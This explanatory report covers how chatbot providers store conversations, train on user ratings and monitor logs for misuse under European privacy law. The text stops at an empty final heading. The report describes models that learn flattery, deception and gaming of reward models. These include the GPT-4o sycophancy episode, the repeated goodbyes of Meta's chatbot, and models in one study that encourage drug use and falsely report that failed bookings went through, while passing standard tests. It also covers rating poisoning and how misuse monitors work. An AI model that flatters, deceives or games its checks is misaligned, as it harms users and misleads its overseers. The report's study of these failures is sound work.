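# How AI providers use user feedback and conversation logs for safety, and what privacy and consumer law allow

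## What is recorded when someone uses a chatbot, and what is it used for?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on computers that their providers control. The provider receives whatever a user types and in most cases keeps it, along with the model's reply and any rating the user gives. Providers use these records to run the service, improve later models and catch people who try to use a model for fraud, hacking or other harm. In Europe, data-protection law restricts all of these uses. Consumer law also applies, mainly when a company does not handle users' data the way it told them it would.

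A conversation log is the stored record of a user's prompts, the model's replies, and the account and technical data attached to them. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a comparison of five consumer chatbots, law professor Christakis (2026) also includes uploaded files, voice recordings, the facts a chatbot retains about a user between chats, and the warning flags that safety systems attach.

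### One conversation, step by step

Agathe, an invented user, lives in Lyon and has a free ChatGPT account. One evening she writes that she has had panic attacks since her divorce and that her doctor has put her on an antidepressant, and asks whether she can drink at her sister's wedding on Saturday. Providers publish policies and help pages but few details of their internal systems, so the following account is a reconstruction from those documents.

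When Agathe presses send, OpenAI receives her question along with other data. The August 2026 version of its *Europe privacy policy* lists the prompt and any attached files, account details such as name and date of birth, the IP address, the browser and device, the time of the request and the user's approximate location.

A safety classifier then scores the prompt. This is a model that estimates whether a text, or sometimes a whole account, shows signs of a given kind of harm. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, describes classifiers that check both prompts and replies against a set of harm categories and assign a severity level. Agathe's message might get a low score for self-harm, and nothing further would happen. A high score could get the conversation flagged, meaning that it awaits possible action or human review, in which the provider's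 staff or contractors read it. The score can also be recorded. OpenAI's guide for developers lists prompts, responses and classifier outputs among the possible contents of its "abuse monitoring logs". That guide covers the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models.

The chatbot replies that a glass or two should be fine. Agathe finds this careless and clicks the thumbs-down button. Her click is explicit feedback, a rating given on purpose. If she had typed "are you sure?" or simply closed the app, that behaviour would have been implicit feedback, from which the provider could still have guessed her opinion. The guess may be wrong, since people also close an app when they have what they came for. OpenAI's policy covers data for both kinds of feedback, including the actions users take and when they submit feedback.

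By now the conversation may be stored in several places. It appears in Agathe's chat history, where she can reopen it. The chatbot's memory feature may have saved a short fact, such as that she takes an antidepressant, to shape later replies. A safety store may hold the text and its scores. Her click can also affect whether a copy goes into a training set. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and that if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or down, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Anthropic also stores the whole related conversation when a user rates a reply, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Agathe was complaining about one sentence on wine, but the conversation attached to her feedback also covers her divorce and her panic attacks.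 Of the five services compared, Christakis found at least two where a single click overrides the opt-out, and recommends that providers end this practice.

Agathe could have opened a Temporary Chat instead. OpenAI leaves these chats out of history, memory and training while they remain temporary. Its safety systems still apply to them, and the company reserves the right to keep them for safety or legal reasons.

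Developers convert many judgements like her thumbs-down into a reward signal, a numerical score for how good each reply was. The training process then adjusts the model's internal values to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the model increasingly produces replies that score highly, whether or not they are what its developers intended. OpenAI (2025) lists users whose settings allow it among the sources of this feedback, along with paid trainers, employees and red-teamers (people who deliberately attack a model to find its faults).

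### Three purposes, one record

A table in OpenAI's policy for Europe lists the data used for each purpose and the legal ground for using it. "User Content", which includes Agathe's message, is listed under all three of the purposes most relevant here.

| Purpose | What OpenAI does with the message | Legal ground it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Running the service | Feeds it to the model to produce a reply | Necessary for the contract with the user |
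| Improving the model | Trains on it, if settings allow or the user gives feedback | Legitimate interests |
| Preventing misuse | Monitors it for fraud, illegal activity and other misuse | A legal obligation where one exists, otherwise legitimate interests |

Chats also have other uses, such as helping OpenAI choose advertisements for people on its Free and Go plans who consent to this use of their past chats.

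The table's rows also overlap more than they appear to. OpenAI tells users that training on their conversations improves the models' safety as well as their abilities. If engineers used Agathe's message to train a classifier to recognise despair, a lawyer could count that work as either improvement or prevention. Christakis wants providers to separate analytics, safety and training in their settings, so that users can see what each switch controls.

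The legal difficulty starts with this overlap. The main European statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, protects personal data, defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Agathe's prompt is personal data, and so is the self-harm score that a classifier attaches to her account. The prompt also contains information about her former husband and her sister, neither of whom has consented. Part of the prompt is special-category data, which includes information on health, sexuality, religion and political opinion, and which European law protects more strictly.

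The GDPR requires anyone who uses personal data to have one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a contract. OpenAI relies on another of them, legitimate interests, for training and much of its monitoring. This ground permits use without consent if the use is necessary and the person's own interests do not outweigh it.

Under purpose limitation, a company also may not reuse data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. Under storage limitation, it may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The three purposes need data for different lengths of time. Producing a reply takes seconds, detecting a pattern of misuse may take weeks, and a good training example could stay useful for years. A provider that keeps one log for all three will be tempted to base the retention period, the time it keeps a record before deleting it, on the purpose that takes longest.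 Keeping a separate copy for each purpose allows different retention periods, but the provider must then be able to say what each copy is for.

### Who decides: consumer accounts, business accounts and zero data retention

So far Agathe has been a consumer. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. For consumer ChatGPT accounts in the European Economic Area, OpenAI names its Irish company as the controller.

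Suppose Agathe asks the same question at work, through an account her employer pays for. The employer now makes most of the decisions about her data. OpenAI processes her chats on the employer's behalf, and its consumer privacy policy no longer covers them. OpenAI does not train on business data by default and lets customers on some plans set the retention period. Agathe has somewhat more privacy from OpenAI, but her employer's administrators may be able to open her chats.

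By default, OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs for all use of its API, including by business customers, to enforce its own usage policies. That fits awkwardly with the role of a processor, which is to handle data for the customer's purposes, because OpenAI seems to be deciding at least one purpose for itself.

Zero data retention is a stricter arrangement under which the provider does not store a business customer's prompts and replies after returning the answer. OpenAI grants it only to customers it has approved, and there are exceptions. Some features still store content. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check. OpenAI may also withdraw the arrangement from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

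Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that consumers cannot get zero data retention from OpenAI, even on paid plans. It also reported that the two companies differed over business customers. Anthropic had begun to require temporary data storage for anyone using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, arguing that sophisticated attacks can spread over many requests and that a provider without logs will miss them. OpenAI agreed that it needs context over time, but was testing a system meant to supply that context without giving OpenAI access to the customer's text.

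### When is a conversation no longer personal?

Providers often respond to privacy concerns by pointing out that they remove identities before training. OpenAI, for example, separates conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying information. This produces de-identified data, which contain no direct identifiers but might still allow someone to recognise the person. Only anonymous data, from which nobody can reasonably recognise the person, fall outside the GDPR.

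The difference depends on how much effort it would take to identify the person. The GDPR takes into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. Even without Agathe's name and account number, the data still describe a recently divorced woman with a particular prescription and a sister who is getting married on Saturday. A colleague might need only a few seconds to recognize her. The GDPR therefore treats data as personal if someone could link them back to a person using additional information, even if the company stores that information separately. OpenAI also promises not to try to re-identify data it has de-identified, which suggests that re-identification is possible.

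In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the existing definition stands for now.

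### What people tell chatbots, and what they expect

Agathe is invented, but her message is plausible. The most detailed study of real conversations is *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024). It uses 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gathered by offering free access to people willing to share their chats. The study used a commercial detector to find personal identifiers and GPT-4 to label the tasks and sensitive topics.

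The detector found at least one identifier in more than 70% of the queries, even though WildChat had already been through one round of identifier removal. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive subject that such detectors do not cover, such as sexual preferences or drug use. About 4% of conversations concerned healthcare, and fewer than 1% politics or religion. Identifiers also appeared in 48% of translation requests, presumably because people paste in whole letters and emails.

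The detector behind the 70% figure overcounted private details in some ways and undercounted them in others. Most of its detections were names of people and organisations, and many of the names belonged to characters in stories. It also mistook some computer code for web addresses, and it missed private details that contained no identifier. The volunteers were not typical users either. They knew that others would see their chats, which should encourage caution, but Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that free access also attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests. The study shows that disclosure is common and that automatic filters miss much of it, but its figure cannot be used as a rate for ChatGPT today.

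*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than rated email or social media posts that way. Even so, nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third had discussed their finances. Across different scenarios in which a company might share the data, respondents cared more about procedural safeguards than about how trustworthy the recipient was.

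These attitudes matter legally because the GDPR makes a person's reasonable expectations part of the assessment of legitimate interests. Christakis cites a Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 American adults, in which 45% thought that chatbot companies should never store health information and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training. The survey measured what people think companies should do, and Christakis found no large, nationally representative study of what people believe companies actually do.

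The smaller studies suggest that many users are confused about privacy. Christakis reports that 76% of participants in one of them lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, although the paper's footnotes credit the figure to two different studies. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes an earlier study by Malki and colleagues in which few people used the available privacy controls, and many misjudged the effects of opting out of training or deleting their data. If Agathe deletes her conversation, for example, it disappears from her history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for safety or legal reasons, and the deletion does not remove a copy that the company has already de-identified for training.

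## How does user feedback change a model, and when does it make the model worse?

A provider should want complaints like Agathe's thumbs-down, because its own tests may never have covered her question about alcohol and antidepressants. But some other users give a thumbs-up to an answer because it is the one they were hoping for. If the provider trains on ratings, both kinds of rating affect the next model.

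### From a click to a new model

Meta has published more than most providers about how it uses ratings to train its models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on the Meta AI chatbot that covers the whole process.

Providers start by collecting ratings. Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. The Meta AI team also considered thumbs, and checked which rating best predicted whether people would come back. If a user hearted ten percentage points more of the replies on the first day, the odds of that user still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up.

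Training requires a score for every reply the model generates, but users haven't rated these replies. The team therefore trained a second model, called a reward model, to estimate the probability that a user would add a heart to a given reply in a conversation. They trained it on a million examples and raised the share of hearted replies in that set to 10%, because hearts are rare in real traffic.

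The predicted rating is then combined with other reward signals. Meta's team had one for helpfulness and one for safety, both based on expert annotators' judgements. During training, the reward models score several of the chatbot's replies to each prompt, and the chatbot learns to favour replies that score highly. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model.

Before releasing a new model to everyone, the company runs an A/B test. A small random share of users gets the new model while others keep the old one, and the company compares their ratings and usage. If the new model does well, the company releases it to everyone and collects the next round of ratings from its conversations.

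### How much weight approval gets

In its simplest form, the combined reward for a reply is

R = r_primary + w × r_feedback

where r_primary is the score from the provider's main signal, r_feedback is the predicted user approval, and w is the weight that engineers give to approval.

Marc, another invented user, is on the same drug as Agathe and wants to hear that he can drink. A candid reply advises him to ask his pharmacist first, and scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted approval. A flattering reply tells him he has earned a night off, and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If predicted approval has weight w, the candid reply's total is 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.5.

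A narrow win can change the model's behaviour a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general name for this kind of training. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βR), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that the model was at first equally likely to give Marc either reply, and that β is 20:

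| Weight w | Candid reply's total | Flattering reply's total | How often the trained model flatters Marc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.275 | 88% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 98% |

Raising w from 0.25 to 0.75 makes the model flatter Marc about seven times as often, even though the two replies and how much users like each one stay the same. Real systems are more complicated than this; Meta's team, for example, trained for hearts, helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts.

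Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. When training optimizes weakly for a score, it makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. When it optimizes strongly, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can be enough, even if corrections score higher on average. A model that almost always corrects the user to begin with hardly changes, because it produces too few agreeing replies for training to reinforce.

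Shapira and colleagues tested how often this happens, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the corrections. Optimising for human preferences by picking the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets made the model more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest.

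### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of ratings apparently making a model worse is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

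Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy. Users who tried the model in the A/B test also seemed to like it. That was weak reassurance, because the test measured usage and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had been trained partly on those same ratings, so it would be expected to pass even if it had learned to flatter.

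Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which their testing did not explicitly cover. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good quantitative results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, but OpenAI also lists more serious faults, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

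By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. User feedback, which had probably helped cause the problem, also helped expose it within days, after offline tests had missed it.

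The effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is less certain than many retellings suggest. OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Its account does not state how much weight the ratings had or compare the model with a version trained without them. OpenAI also wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

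OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was more direct and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way before. But the first statement describes this feedback as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so perhaps only the separate reward signal was new.

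OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would let some users try certain updates early and comment on them, and would list known limitations in future release notes.

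### What happened to GPT-4o afterwards

The rollback removed one update but left GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and then brought it back. According to OpenAI (2026), some paying users had said they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it through the API.

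By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. More than 20,000 had signed petitions over the retirement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some users really loved the model and that it was causing some users harm they did not want. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. These allegations concern GPT-4o in general, not just the few days of the April update.

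Better testing before launch would not fully solve the problem Altman's remark points to. A model that is valuable to some people and harmful to others may still have an excellent average rating.

Users have continued to complain about flattery in later models. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever. The reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise, but they are too few to settle the matter.

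### What Meta found with live users

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much a single feedback signal can change a model. Meta's experiment with hearts is more informative because Han and colleagues trained three versions of the same model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

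| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to only about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies, since the rate rose from 0.1% of replies to 0.128%. Along with this gain, the model became noticeably more cheerful and lost a sixth of its helpfulness score. In their introduction, Han and colleagues describe the gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with that loss.

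Users often add a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily optimised model therefore learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day, and did so again on the next turn. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

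The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes scored justified refusals too low because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only marginally, so the team relied on the separate safety reward instead. Lowering the weight worked better, and at 0.1 the team saw no repeated goodbyes and only a small loss of helpfulness.

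Predicted ratings can also be useful without training a chatbot on them. Han and colleagues used them to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none optimised for hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. A provider could use such scores to spot an update that users will dislike before releasing it. The team warns against relying on the scores alone because they mainly capture positive tone.

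Researchers on a second Meta project were more cautious about ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies in test chats and in real users' conversations. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, meaning how many people chatted and how much.

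Version 12 was the exception. Its replies beat its predecessor's 70.7% of the time according to the reward model based on user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%. According to a second reward model, based on internal test chats, they won only 43.7% of the time. With real users, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The new model had learned to exploit errors in the first reward model. Meta now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep the win rate below 65%.

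Nie and colleagues also concluded that models that predict user behaviour, including thumbs ratings, were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users tend to skip the rating when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so training on thumbs favours long answers over useful questions. They also rate at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The proportion of positive ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score the topic instead of the reply. The reward model may also respond more to a user's earlier good mood than to the reply. Meta used predicted thumbs only as an extra score for choosing which replies to train on.

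Real conversations still helped the team find faults, such as the model often answering Hindi speakers in English. After the team collected failures from live traffic and trained on corrected examples, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. In a live test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic had 10.6% deeper engagement than one trained on prompts from older versions. This suggests that recent logs are more useful than old ones for improving a model in this way.

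Engagement is a limited measure of success because users who are becoming dependent on an AI character also chat more, and a seven-day test cannot distinguish them from users who simply enjoy chatting.

### Learning from the next message

Most users never click a feedback button, but many say in the conversation what is wrong. They correct the model, repeat the request or ask for more detail, and developers can treat these messages as implicit feedback. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has the model read the user's next message and classify it as positive, neutral or negative. The model is instructed to lean towards negative if the message sounds neutral, which shows that the labels are partly guesses.

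In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. The conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly came to test and compare models. More than half of the labelled messages were feedback, most of it negative. GPT-4o-mini, which they used to detect feedback automatically, found only 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback were something else.

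Praise was a less reliable guide than complaint. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when Liu and colleagues read them, they found users thanking the model for not refusing improper requests. Some of the praise in LMSYS came from people trying to jailbreak a model (talk it out of its safety rules). A provider that rewarded every praised response would therefore reward some unsafe ones.

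Complaints were also hard to use. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model use each complaint to rewrite the reply that prompted it, then trained smaller models on the rewrites. After training on rewrites from WildChat data, Vicuna-7B improved from 6.09 to 6.86 on a test of short questions, but fell from 26.0 to 23.4 on a test of longer, more complex requests. It scored 28.7 on the second test when trained instead on the stronger model's answers to randomly chosen prompts, without feedback.

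*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports a better result with the same kind of data. Its method compares the model's original reply with the one it would have given had it already seen the user's next message, and trains the model towards the second. Training on WildChat conversations this way improved performance on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without damaging other abilities. The two results suggest that the logs contain useful information, but that their value for training depends heavily on how developers extract it.

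The choice of signal matters at least as much. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared several signals. Choosing replies that tend to get long answers from users gave a 12-point lead over the baseline in annotators' judgements, but signals of this type also led to more controversial or unfriendly messages. Choosing replies by whether the user answered at all had the worst such effect, possibly because provocative messages tend to get answers. Combining length with signs of joy gave a 9.5-point lead and cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

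### Who rates, and who does not

The people who rate replies are unrepresentative of users as a whole. On Meta AI, hearts clustered in conversations about emotional bonds with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. When Han and colleagues optimised for hearts, the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People who look up a quick fact and leave have little influence on such a signal. People who have opted out of training also have little influence, unless they rate a reply on a service where rating overrides the opt-out.

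A missing thumbs-up is also ambiguous, because the reply may have been bad or the user may have been in a hurry. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that implicit feedback has no definite negative examples and suffers from selection bias. The paper proposes a statistical correction and reports that it makes reward models more accurate. Such a correction can adjust for patterns in who responds, but it cannot recover the opinions of people who never do.

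Chatbot users also judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this produces more sycophancy than asking independent raters, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it.

There is some evidence that people prefer more agreeable replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies. To judge agreeableness, they used an automatic grader that matched the majority of human raters on 92% of 299 examples. In all three collections, the most common outcome was a tie, in which both replies were equally agreeable. Across all pairs, people leaned towards the more agreeable reply by 10.6 percentage points among Anthropic's crowdworkers and 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers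 to their own questions. They leaned that way by only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. The collections differed most when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. On those claims, Chatbot Arena voters leaned towards agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned against it by 2.3. Of the three groups, Arena voters most resemble people who click thumbs up or down in ChatGPT. The collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of judging answers to one's own question. It does support Bhattacharjee and colleagues' proposal to recruit a more representative group of raters and rebalance the data before training, so that the model is not rewarded for agreeing when it should correct the user.

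Feedback from a small pool of raters is also easier to manipulate. If 0.1% of replies receive a heart, a million replies produce about 1,000 hearts, and a group that adds 100 more to one kind of reply would supply nearly a tenth of the total. Such deliberate poisoning could push a model towards a political line or away from its safety rules, and it may be hard to tell from sincere enthusiasm. Meta's team kept hostile ratings in its data and relied on the separate safety reward to counter them. Providers could also limit how much any one account contributes. Meta already caps each AI character's share of its training conversations at 3%, though it does this to keep the data balanced.

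### Approval now, harm later

Even honest and representative ratings can come too early. Marc rates the reply within seconds, but he finds out whether it was good advice at the party or the next morning, after his thumbs-up has gone into the data. Providers could wait for later signs, such as whether he returns next week, but Han and colleagues caution that long-term outcomes are much harder to predict from a single reply. He might also come back because the chatbot tells him what he wants to hear.

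In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and gave it good ratings for encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed, and users who could not see the error gave poor ratings if the chatbot admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

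The team then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before the training. An average rating wouldn't reveal the problem either, since 98% of users were getting good answers.

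The remedies worked only in part. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from safety training, which made up as much as 75% of the data. This did little to stop harmful replies in the therapy scenario but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking scenario, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in this weather.

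The researchers simulated these users and designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the study cannot show how many real people rate this way. It shows that even a small minority of such users can be enough to make a model behave badly, and that the usual tests may miss it. The same pattern also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy: subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would prevent training from making the model more sycophantic. In Marc's case, with w at 0.75, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher, so a penalty of 0.1 would restore the original even split. But the provider needs a reliable way to detect undue agreement, which can be as subtle as leaving out an objection. A model may also learn to evade the detector,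 just as version 12 of Meta's character model exploited its reward model.

Providers can also rely less on human ratings and have AI judges score replies against written rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a version of this using rules built around values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to go wrong. Training a small model under judges that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training under judges that played them down. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by almost 7 points across 14 models. A chatbot's memory feature can supply the same kind of information, so even if a provider stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, its model could still agree too readily with the users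 it has the most information about.

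## How do providers find misuse in conversation logs?

Providers search conversations for misuse because they cannot rely on feedback to reveal it. A user who gets good help writing a phishing email, for example, has no reason to click thumbs-down. Software checks each message as it arrives, and other software later looks for patterns across an account. People investigate the cases that seem most serious. The provider may then warn, restrict or ban the user, and use the confirmed case to improve its classifiers and the model's refusals.

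### Checks during the conversation

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes safety classifiers that are Claude models, either trained for the task or given instructions. Several run at the same time during a conversation, each to detect one type of harm. Together they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so each check has to use little compute.

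A classifier's result can change the reply before the user sees it. If someone seems to be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the model's answer. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the model from answering.

Providers also check uploaded images by hash-matching. The software turns each image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material, so it finds only images that someone has already identified. OpenAI also uses a classifier made by the child-protection organisation Thorn, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

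OpenAI's arrangement is otherwise similar. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and user reports. The automated tools cover prompts, replies and uploads, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Google gives much less detail about Gemini, but mentions classifiers, protections within the model and the disabling of malicious accounts. Microsoft's classifiers for Azure customers belong to the same stage.

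### Why one message is often not enough

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that a harmless-looking request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or someone running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores one request at a time cannot tell these users apart, because the difference is in the pattern of requests.

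Sumers and colleagues built a system for Anthropic that looks for patterns across conversations. A language model first condenses each exchange, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, any real-world outcome and details such as the language used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single input, so a model can read them together, usually all from one user, and write a report on how that person uses Claude. The report describes possible harms, assigns them to a severity tier and cites representative exchanges.

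The tier helps decide which reports a human reviewer reads. If the reviewer agrees that a report suggests a violation, they open the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample is a useful safeguard because the model chose the cited exchanges and may have picked ones that fit its conclusion.

Anthropic gives the model a list of harms to look for and tells it to flag anything else that is overtly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which the list did not cover. A classifier trained only on known types of harm might well have missed them.

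Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for assessing harm. Those are good results, but at that accuracy rate, a report based on 200 summaries would include about eight that were not accurate enough. Sumers and colleagues also found the account-level reports "highly reliable" in practice. They measured how well the harm tiers matched human judgement but published no figures, although the tiers affect users more directly than the individual summaries do.

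Serious attacks can also consist of ordinary-looking requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into a software company and took data from thousands of customer organisations. The attacker used Claude to understand the company's login systems and to build tools for exporting data in bulk, which are tasks developers ask for help with every day.

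The main argument for keeping logs is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the examples of espionage campaigns, extortion campaigns, and someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic relied on this argument when it introduced 30-day retention for its most capable models in June 2026, though Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports a newer arrangement that lets business customers store the logs themselves.

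The argument is sound, but it does not establish how long providers need to keep the logs, or whether they need the full text rather than a summary or a score. Summaries do not fully resolve privacy concerns, and Anthropic applies the same access rules to its summaries as to the original conversations.

Analysis after the event can also come too late for the victims. In one of Anthropic's cases, the attackers went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A daily check of account activity could have led to a ban, but not in time to prevent the break-in.

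### From one account to a network

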